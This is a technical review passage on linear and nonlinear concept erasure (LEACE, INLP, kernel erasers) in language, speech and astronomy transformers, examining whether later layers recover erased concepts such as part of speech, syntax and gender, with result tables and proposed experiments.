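Sequential fitting takes more storage or more computation. Belrose and colleagues saved the activations of every token between steps, which took up to 500 gigabytes. Recomputing the activations avoids storing them, but the computation then grows with the square of the number of layers.

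They scrubbed part of speech from seven left-to-right language models. They fit the erasers on about 4 million tokens and evaluated them on about as many, with labels from a tagging program. The table gives the prediction loss in bits per byte, where lower is better. The last column is the loss of a predictor that uses only each token's overall frequency.

| Model | Unedited | Random directions | LEACE | SAL | Token frequency only |
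|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Belrose and colleagues take this as strong evidence that these models rely heavily on linearly encoded part-of-speech information. They attribute SAL's higher losses to the damage it does to other information, and note that using SAL alone would have led them to overestimate the importance of part of speech.

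LEACE's own figures may be overestimates for the same reason. In three of the four Pythia models, scrubbing made predictions worse than those based on token frequencies alone. A model that had lost only part-of-speech information should do better than that, because it could still use the topic of a text or repeat a name from the previous sentence. Small distortions at each layer probably add up until later layers receive activations unlike any from their training.

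The random control would not reveal this. In a vector with thousands of entries, 17 random directions account for well under 1% of the variance on average, while the directions that separate nouns from verbs probably account for more. A fairer control would move the activations the same distance as LEACE does, but along directions unrelated to part of speech.

Applying LEACE at one layer of BERT had mild effects through most of the network, while scrubbing LLaMA and Pythia by applying it at every layer severely harmed them. This suggests that later layers may rebuild the tags after a single erasure, which repeated erasure would prevent. However, accumulated damage from repeated erasure would produce the same pattern. The prediction tasks also differed, since BERT's input included the words it had to predict, while LLaMA and Pythia had to predict the next word from the previous ones.

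Scrubbing also doesn't rule out nonlinear use of the concept, since a difference in spread can pass through every eraser. Belrose and colleagues applied the eraser to each block's input immediately after normalization. In LLaMA and Pythia, the block processes this normalized copy while the original vector continues past the block. Erasing the concept from the copy limits what the block receives but leaves the concept in the original vector.

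Belrose and colleagues say that scrubbing still needs much more validation, especially on concepts narrower than part of speech and with tests of whether the model's behaviour changes as expected.

### Scrubbing syntax from a translation model

In *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, Kumon and Yanaka (2025) used scrubbing on narrower concepts. They trained small transformers from scratch, each with three encoder layers and three decoder layers. One version translated English sentences into Japanese, and another converted them into logical formulas.

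In the 80,000 training sentences, prepositional phrases modified only direct objects, as in "The child gave the pen on the table to Liam". In the main test, they modified indirect objects, as in "The friend gave the girl in the room a hat". A model that has learned the rules of syntax should handle both. The translation model was right on 99.9% of familiar sentence types but only 47.0% of the new ones. Kumon and Yanaka then searched for a subnetwork (a subset of the model's weights) that does better, and found one with 91.4% accuracy on the new sentences.

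To find out whether the subnetwork used syntax, they scrubbed two kinds of information from its layers: constituency, represented by labels for the beginnings and ends of phrases, and dependency relations between words. Completely scrubbing either one reduced accuracy on the new sentences to almost zero, except for dependency in translation. Accuracy fell much less when they scrubbed only the labels for prepositional phrases that modify indirect objects, the structure under test. They conclude that the subnetwork relies partly on a method that doesn't follow the rules of syntax.

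This conclusion holds only if the narrow erasure worked. If the information survived in nonlinear form, the subnetwork could have kept using syntax. Kumon and Yanaka acknowledge that LEACE may miss such information but argue that its impact "should be negligible". After scrubbing, they trained a linear probe on the encoder's last layer. The probe labelled every word correctly in 0% of sentences in almost all conditions, and in at most 9.7% in any condition.

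Linear probes cannot show whether nonlinear information survives LEACE. LEACE is designed to make linear probes fail, so they would score badly in either case.

Scoring whole sentences weakens the test further, because a probe can recover much of the syntax and still score near zero. The example with the girl and the hat has ten words. A probe that labelled 60% of words correctly, independently of one another, would get all ten right in only 0.6% of such sentences. The highest score, 9.7%, would correspond to labelling about 79% of words correctly.

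That highest score came after they had removed all dependency relations. Guessing the same relation for every word could never label a whole sentence correctly, so the probe found some dependency information that was still linearly encoded. Dependency was also the only concept whose complete removal did not reduce translation performance to almost zero. Incomplete erasure might explain both results, though Kumon and Yanaka do not say whether the 9.7% came from a translation model.

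Their behavioural evidence is better. Completely scrubbing constituency reduces accuracy to almost zero, so any constituency information that remained in nonlinear form was evidently not enough for the model to do the task. General damage could also cause this drop, so they tested whether a linear probe could still translate individual content words from the encoder's vectors. The probe's accuracy fell only from 87.9% to 83.8% in the subnetwork for indirect objects. They report no random-direction control for the drop in task accuracy.

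Two further results are hard to attribute to damage or to failed erasure. In the first, adding training sentences in which relative clauses modify indirect objects, as a hint, raised accuracy on the new sentences by about 40 points, but scrubbing the narrow concept removed most of that gain. In the second, a test on prepositional phrases attached to subjects, scrubbing the labels for modified direct objects considerably improved accuracy, especially for logical formulas. Damage would not normally improve a model, and it was as if the subnetwork had learned to expect such phrases only after a verb.

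So narrow scrubbing does change what these models can do, but the subnetwork may have kept some accuracy in the main test either by using a method that ignores syntax or by reconstructing the erased structure. Reconstruction is plausible because the narrow concept combines two facts, that a phrase modifies a noun and that the noun is an indirect object. The network may represent these separately and combine them after the edit. Kumon and Yanaka's claim could be tested by training a nonlinear probe for the narrow labels at each layer and comparing its per-word accuracy with that of always guessing the most common label.

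### Recent work on reinserted activations

No published study appears to have put linearly and nonlinearly erased versions of the same activations back into a language model and compared what later layers recover. Recent papers cover parts of this experiment. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain (2026)* tested LEACE and INLP on activations from three language models and found that new linear probes did worse after erasure, but did not generate responses from the edited activations.

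To steer Qwen2.5-7B away from toxicity, Simai and colleagues also compared their nonlinear edit with an affine map that matches means and covariances. They adjusted each method's strength until the continuations were about equally relevant to their prompts. At a mild setting, the nonlinear edit did slightly better on both toxicity (0.074 versus 0.078) and perplexity (3.81 versus 3.94). At a stronger setting, the affine map reduced toxicity slightly more (0.034 versus 0.037), but its perplexity was higher (5.28 versus 4.77). The nonlinear edit's advantage was therefore modest. Because no transformer layers followed the edit, the comparison could not test whether later layers recover erased information.

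Zhang, Bietti and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*, ran the closest test of whether later layers recover information removed by least-squares erasure. They used AION-1, a transformer that processes images and brightness measurements of galaxies, to predict redshift, a measure of a galaxy's distance. They erased spatial extent, or how widely a galaxy's light is spread, from the output of the first of 12 blocks. Linear probes could read it again one layer later.

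Spatial extent is continuous, and for continuous concepts the LEACE guarantee covers only least-squares regression. Zhang and colleagues probed with ridge regression, which is closely related, so the concept probably returned because the next layer restored it, not because the probe fell outside the guarantee. AION-1 represents each image as 576 patches, and attention in the second block probably compares them to work out the galaxy's extent again, much as the first block did.

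## Whether early and late layers differ

Zhang and colleagues erased spatial extent only at the first of AION-1's 12 blocks, so their result doesn't show whether a late block would also have restored it. Finding out would take the same test at many depths of one model. The closest example is *On the Encoding of Gender in Transformer-based ASR Representations* (Krishnan, Abdullah and Klakow, 2024), which erased gender throughout two speech-recognition models. Early layers recovered it almost entirely, and the last two layers recovered none. But earlier erasers had already edited the late layers' input many times.

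### Gender in two speech-recognition models

Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT are transformers that divide a recording into short stretches of sound, called frames, and produce a vector for each one. A final linear layer assigns a speech symbol to each frame. Krishnan and colleagues used large 24-layer versions, fine-tuned for transcription on 960 hours of audiobooks, and kept the weights fixed. The recordings came from Librispeech, a collection of audiobooks, and TIMIT, in which speakers of American dialects read set sentences. No speaker appeared in both the training and the test data.

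They used concept scrubbing, fitting each LEACE eraser to individual frames labelled with the speaker's gender, and trained three probes per layer:

- a linear probe on the erased input, to check the erasure
- a small neural network on the same input, to detect nonlinear traces
- a linear probe on the layer's output, before the next erasure

The linear probes took the average of all frames in a recording.

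In Wav2Vec2, the linear input probes scored near chance at every layer, so the erasure had worked. But in the early layers, the output probes detected gender almost as well as in the unedited model. The neural network probe could also detect gender in the erased input, especially in the early layers. Both effects weakened with depth, and in the last two layers all the linear probes were near chance. Krishnan and colleagues conclude that gender can be erased from the later layers of both models without being recovered.

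"Near chance" is approximate here. The Librispeech test set has only 40 speakers, so misclassifying every recording of one speaker lowers accuracy by about 2.5 points. Two thirds of the TIMIT test speakers are men, so chance accuracy there is about 67%.

In the early layers, the output probe did better than the neural network on the input. Krishnan and colleagues attribute this to the layer's larger capacity, but averaging could also explain it. Suppose one entry of each frame has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for men and 3 for women, and the frames are independent. Averaging over 100 frames reduces the standard deviations to 0.1 and 0.3. Their ratio is unchanged, so a nonlinear probe on the average can reach at most 74% accuracy, the same as on a single frame.

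A transformer layer processes the frames before they are averaged. If it computes the absolute value in each frame, the average over 100 frames is about 0.80 for men and 2.39 for women, with standard deviations of 0.06 and 0.18. A linear probe then almost never makes a mistake. The gain would be smaller with real frames, which are not independent. But if the neural network also received averaged input, its accuracy probably underestimates how much information the next layer could use.

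### The effect on transcription

The word error rate counts transcription errors per 100 words spoken. The table gives it before and after scrubbing.

| Model | Recordings | Unedited | Scrubbed | Relative increase |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Wav2Vec2 | TIMIT | 23.96 | 24.18 | 1% |
| Wav2Vec2 | Librispeech | 2.76 | 2.77 | 0.4% |
| HuBERT | TIMIT | 19.23 | 21.57 | 12% |
| HuBERT | Librispeech | 2.07 | 2.90 | 40% |

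Krishnan and colleagues describe the effect as slight in most cases, which is true of Wav2Vec2, but HuBERT made 40% more errors on audiobooks. The increase could have occurred because HuBERT uses gender information or because the repeated edits damaged other information. They report no control with random directions that would distinguish the two.

They also argue that any nonlinear trace of gender in the last layer is lost, because everything after that layer is linear. This holds for the scores the model gives to speech symbols, but picking the highest-scoring symbol is not linear and could in principle reveal gender, as the choice of an occupation can.

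### Gender in the first and last frames

In unedited Wav2Vec2, a linear probe detects gender about as well at layer 21 as at layer 10, but the two layers behave very differently after erasure. To find out why, Krishnan and colleagues took ten equally spaced frames from each recording and trained a separate linear probe for each position.

In the last four layers of the fine-tuned models, probes could detect gender only in the first and last frames, and their accuracy was near chance at the eight positions between them. In the final layer of Wav2Vec2, a probe trained on the first frame also worked on the last, so the two frames encode gender along similar directions. Recordings often begin and end in silence, so the model has probably moved information about the speaker into those frames from elsewhere. Krishnan and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning cleared gender from the middle frames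 to make room for linguistic information. They think gender is easy to remove from late layers because only a few frames encode it, and hard to remove from early layers, where it is spread across all the frames.

Whether frames encode gender along the same direction matters more than location, which can't be the reason on its own because the eraser edits every frame. LEACE deletes a single direction for gender, which equalizes the class means over all frames. This removes the linear signal from every frame if they all share that direction. If different positions use different directions, the deletion corrects only the average, and the next layer can still extract gender from individual frames. In the extreme case, the difference between women and men points in opposite directions in the first and last frames, so the average difference is zero and LEACE removes nothing.

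Scrubbing the models before fine-tuning would test the explanation based on location, because at that stage the late layers of Wav2Vec2 reveal gender at almost every position. If those layers recovered gender after erasure, that would support the explanation. If they did not, depth or repeated erasure would be more likely causes. The result would not be clear-cut, because even before fine-tuning, the final layer uses the same gender directions at most positions.

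The averaged probes might also miss traces in the late layers. These models produce about 50 frames per second, so in a ten-second recording the first and last frames make up only 0.4% of the average. A difference in spread confined to those two frames would barely change the average. Training nonlinear probes directly on the two frames would be a more sensitive test.

### Repeated erasure

By the time activations reach layer 23, earlier erasers have edited them more than 20 times, whereas layer 2 receives activations with almost no previous edits. Late layers could therefore fail to recover gender because of the accumulated edits, even if depth itself made no difference.

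One possibility is that damage from erasure accumulates across layers. Fitting the erasers in sequence, as *LEACE* recommends, adapts each eraser to the changed activations, but the layers' weights were still trained on unedited ones. This explanation is more plausible for HuBERT than for Wav2Vec2, where it is unlikely because the late layers still transcribed speech almost as accurately as before.

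The other possibility is that repeated erasure gradually removes the remaining traces of gender. Whenever a layer turns a nonlinear trace into a linear one, the next eraser deletes the linear copy. By the data processing inequality, the total information about gender in all the frames cannot increase from one layer to the next. The last layers may then fail to recover gender because too little information about it is left. However, the original nonlinear trace can survive the deletion, because each layer adds its output to the vector it received.

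A single-layer design would separate depth from accumulation. For each layer L, researchers would run the model in four ways:

1. Leave all activations unedited.
2. Apply LEACE after layer L only.
3. Apply LEACE after every layer from 1 to L.
4. Make edits of the same size along directions unrelated to gender after layers 1 to L − 1, then apply LEACE after layer L.

They would then train new linear probes on the output of layer L + 1 and compute the share of the signal that came back:

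$$R_L=\frac{a_{\text{erased}}-c}{a_{\text{unedited}}-c}$$

Here a is the probe's accuracy and c is chance accuracy. A value of 1 means full recovery, and 0 means none. If R₂₂ were high after a single erasure but near zero after scrubbing, accumulation would explain the speech result. If R₂₂ were low in both cases, layer 23 itself would be worse at recovering gender. The fourth run distinguishes general damage from the loss of gender traces.

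Comparing early and late layers requires probing one layer after each erasure. Probing only the final layer would give the network 22 layers to recover the information after an erasure at layer 2, but only two after an erasure at layer 22.

Existing single-layer experiments don't settle whether early and late layers differ. Elazar and colleagues' test on BERT comes closest, but it used INLP, and the effect of depth on the recovery of part of speech reversed when they hid the word. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) applied LEACE to three concepts at each of BERT's 12 layers and compared the results with random erasures of matched energy, a control that the language-model scrubbing experiments lacked. Erasing negation at layer 6 reduced accuracy on a language-inference task from 59% to 45.7%, but erasure in the deep layers slightly improved performance on average. The study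 measured changes in activations and task performance, but not whether later layers restored the concept.

Henry (2026) reports in *The Concept Allocation Zone* that removing a concept's direction had much the same effect at different depths in some language models, but that the choice of layer mattered in others. Henry attributes the difference to how redundantly a model encodes the concept. This evidence is weak because Henry retracted some of the preprint's original claims in its second version.

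### An erased interference term that returns

Work on merged models shows how an early–late difference can arise with only one erasure per run. Merging takes two fine-tuned versions of the same base model and adds both sets of weight changes to it. The combined effect is usually not the sum of the two separate effects. Zhu (2026), in *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*, measured the discrepancy inside Qwen2.5-1.5B, a 28-layer language model, by running each prompt through four models:

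$$I_\ell=h_\ell^{AB}-h_\ell^{A}-h_\ell^{B}+h_\ell^{0}$$

Each h is the vector for the prompt's last token at the input to layer ℓ. The superscripts stand for the merged model, the two models with one set of changes each, and the base model. If the effects of the two sets of changes were additive, the value of I would be zero.

Zhu subtracted this term from the merged model's activations at one depth, ran the remaining layers, and measured how much of the term was present at the end.

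| Depth of erasure | Size of the term at the output, relative to the unedited run |
|---:|---:|
| 3 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.99 |
| 14 | 0.94 |
| 20 | 0.84 |

After erasure at depth 8, the rebuilt term also pointed in almost the same direction as the original, with a cosine similarity of 0.99. Zhu had predicted that at most 95% of the term would return. For a merger of coding and safety training, erasure at depths 3 and 8 had almost no effect on the interference in the model's output, while erasure at depths 20 and 25 reduced it.

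The interference term compares four models on the same prompt. It has no labels or classes, so it is not a concept. The weight changes that produce it remain in the later layers, which can generate new interference even from input that contains none. The word "She" enters a model only once, at the beginning. These percentages therefore can't be used to estimate how much gender a language model would recover.

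They do show that the number of remaining layers can matter even when edits don't accumulate. But the difference was fairly small, and the model still rebuilt 84% of the term with about eight layers left.

### Remaining layers, copies and self-repair

The peak at BERT's layer 11 might be explained by there being fewer layers left to recover the erased information. That doesn't explain the speech result, because Krishnan and colleagues probed each layer's own output, so gender had to be recovered within a single layer in every case.

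Another explanation is that the activations contain copies of the concept elsewhere. In AION-1, all 12 attention heads in the first block, which run in parallel, carried some information about spatial extent. A linear probe on the best head explained 76.7% of the variance, and a probe on the other 11 explained 77.1%.

When Zhang and colleagues erased spatial extent from the block's full output, the share of variance that a linear probe could explain fell from 90.3% to zero. After the next block's attention step, it was back to 90.9%, compared with 91.2% in the unedited model. That block's feed-forward part had not yet run, which supports the idea that attention restored the concept. However, the probe that confirmed the erasure used the average of all 585 tokens, so individual tokens could still have differed.

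The network restored only part of the erased information. At its final layer, the share of redshift variance that a linear probe could explain fell by 5.4 points, compared with 1.1 points when a control eraser was fitted to shuffled labels.

Whether extra copies of a concept make it easier to recover from early or late layers may depend on the concept and the training task. In a language model, a pronoun's gender starts at one token and attention spreads it to others, so a late layer may contain more copies than an early one. In fine-tuned speech models, gender is present in most frames in the early layers but in only two at the end.

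Self-repair could also favour recovery from early erasure. According to Zhu's summary, when researchers disable one component of a transformer, later components partly make up for the loss of its effect on the output, to a degree that varies between prompts. McGrath and colleagues (2023) called this the Hydra effect, and Rushing and Nanda (2024) studied it further. An early edit leaves more components that could compensate. But a model could restore its output without making an erased label readable again.

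Comparing what later layers add to the activations with and without the erasure would help identify self-repair. Suppose layer 9 of a language model normally adds some information about gender. If it adds the same amount after an erasure at layer 6, it is doing its usual computation on the remaining copies. If it adds more, it is compensating for the erasure. Zhu's interference term fits usual computation better than compensation. The term returned even after edits in the wrong direction, but the activations as a whole never returned to the path they would have followed without the edit.

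Rescaling by normalization accounts for at most 30% of self-repair, according to the same summary. Normalization can also make an erased concept linearly detectable. Suppose women's activations are (10, 1) and (10, −1) equally often, and men's are (10, 3) and (10, −3). Both classes have mean (10, 0), so LEACE changes nothing. If the next layer first divides each vector by its length, the first entry becomes 0.995 for women and 0.958 for men. The class means now differ, and a linear probe can identify gender perfectly. This can happen at any depth where the classes differ in spread.

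### Linear separability at different depths

A linear eraser might also remove more in late layers because concepts become more linear there. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, trained linear probes throughout ResNet-50, an image-recognition network. The probes' error rate fell from 99% on the raw pixels to 94% after the first of 16 residual blocks and 31% after the last, with hardly any increases in between. The layers made existing information easier for a linear classifier to use without adding any.

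Those probes predicted the categories the network was trained to recognize. There is no such reason to expect a speech model to make gender more linear. In the 35 language models Henry studied, the separation between a concept's class means, relative to the spread of the classes, often peaked at more than one layer. A concept can also become easier to read linearly while its nonlinear traces remain.

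An increase in linear separability can't explain the speech results either. Linear probes on unedited Wav2Vec2 did about equally well at layers 10 and 21, but the two layers differed greatly after erasure.

Early and late layers might differ in a related property, whether a concept points in the same direction in different contexts. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) studied this property in *How are linear representations learned?*. Their measure, α, is the cosine similarity between two difference vectors. For gender, these could be the difference between the representations of female and male nurses and the same difference for surgeons.

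Yang and colleagues don't discuss erasure, but α affects how much a linear eraser leaves behind. Suppose the two differences are equally long, all four groups are equally common, and the eraser is an orthogonal projection. Deleting the average difference removes what the two have in common. The share of each difference that remains is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha}{2}}$$

and the two remainders point in opposite directions. A linear probe gains nothing from them, but a nonlinear one can combine them with occupation to recover gender.

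For a deep network without nonlinear functions, and under several simplifying assumptions, Yang and colleagues derive how α changes over L layers:

$$\operatorname{arctanh}\alpha_\ell=\Big(1-\frac{\ell}{L}\Big)\operatorname{arctanh}\alpha_{\text{input}}+\frac{\ell}{L}\operatorname{arctanh}\alpha_L$$

If α is 0 at the input and 0.9 at the end of an eight-layer network, the two formulas together give:

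| Layer | α | Share of each difference left by the eraser |
|---:|---:|---:|
| Input | 0 | 71% |
| 2 | 0.35 | 57% |
| 4 | 0.63 | 43% |
| 6 | 0.80 | 31% |
| 8 | 0.90 | 22% |

If a concept's direction becomes more consistent across occupations with depth, linear erasure leaves larger nonlinear traces in early layers than in late ones, even if a linear probe predicts the concept equally well at every layer. The direction shared by the first and last frames in Wav2Vec2 shows the same kind of consistency, but across positions in a recording rather than across occupations.

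Evidence that α rises with depth comes from vision models. Yang and colleagues found this pattern in small image-recognition networks and in DINOv3, an image transformer. They measured only the final layer of Gemma 4, a language model. The formula also assumes that the training targets and inputs have a simple structure, and α need not rise if the targets are less consistent than the inputs.

### Linear and kernel erasers at different depths

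If linear erasure leaves more nonlinear information in early layers, kernel erasure should improve on it more there than in late layers. A search of arXiv found no experiments that compare linear and kernel erasers at every layer of one model, so the claim that kernel erasure helps more in early layers is an inference.

Several steps in this inference are weakly supported. The speech study found more nonlinear information about gender in early layers, but its late layers had already been through many erasures. Ravfogel and colleagues ran their main tests of kernel erasure on word vectors, which have no layers. The largest comparison of newer erasers, by Avitan and colleagues, used only activations from halfway through the layers. Even if early layers contain more nonlinear information, a particular kernel may fail to remove it.

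Kernel erasure could also do more harm in early layers than in late ones. Nonlinear edits can distort other information, and small distortions from an early edit have more layers in which to grow.

To test the claim, researchers would fit both erasers separately at each layer, match them for damage to the controls, and compare how much gender information a new nonlinear probe recovers. If the claim is right, the kernel eraser's advantage should shrink with depth. If attention restores the concept from other tokens one layer later, as it apparently did in AION-1, an eraser that works on one vector at a time could have a large advantage on the erased activations and almost none in later layers.
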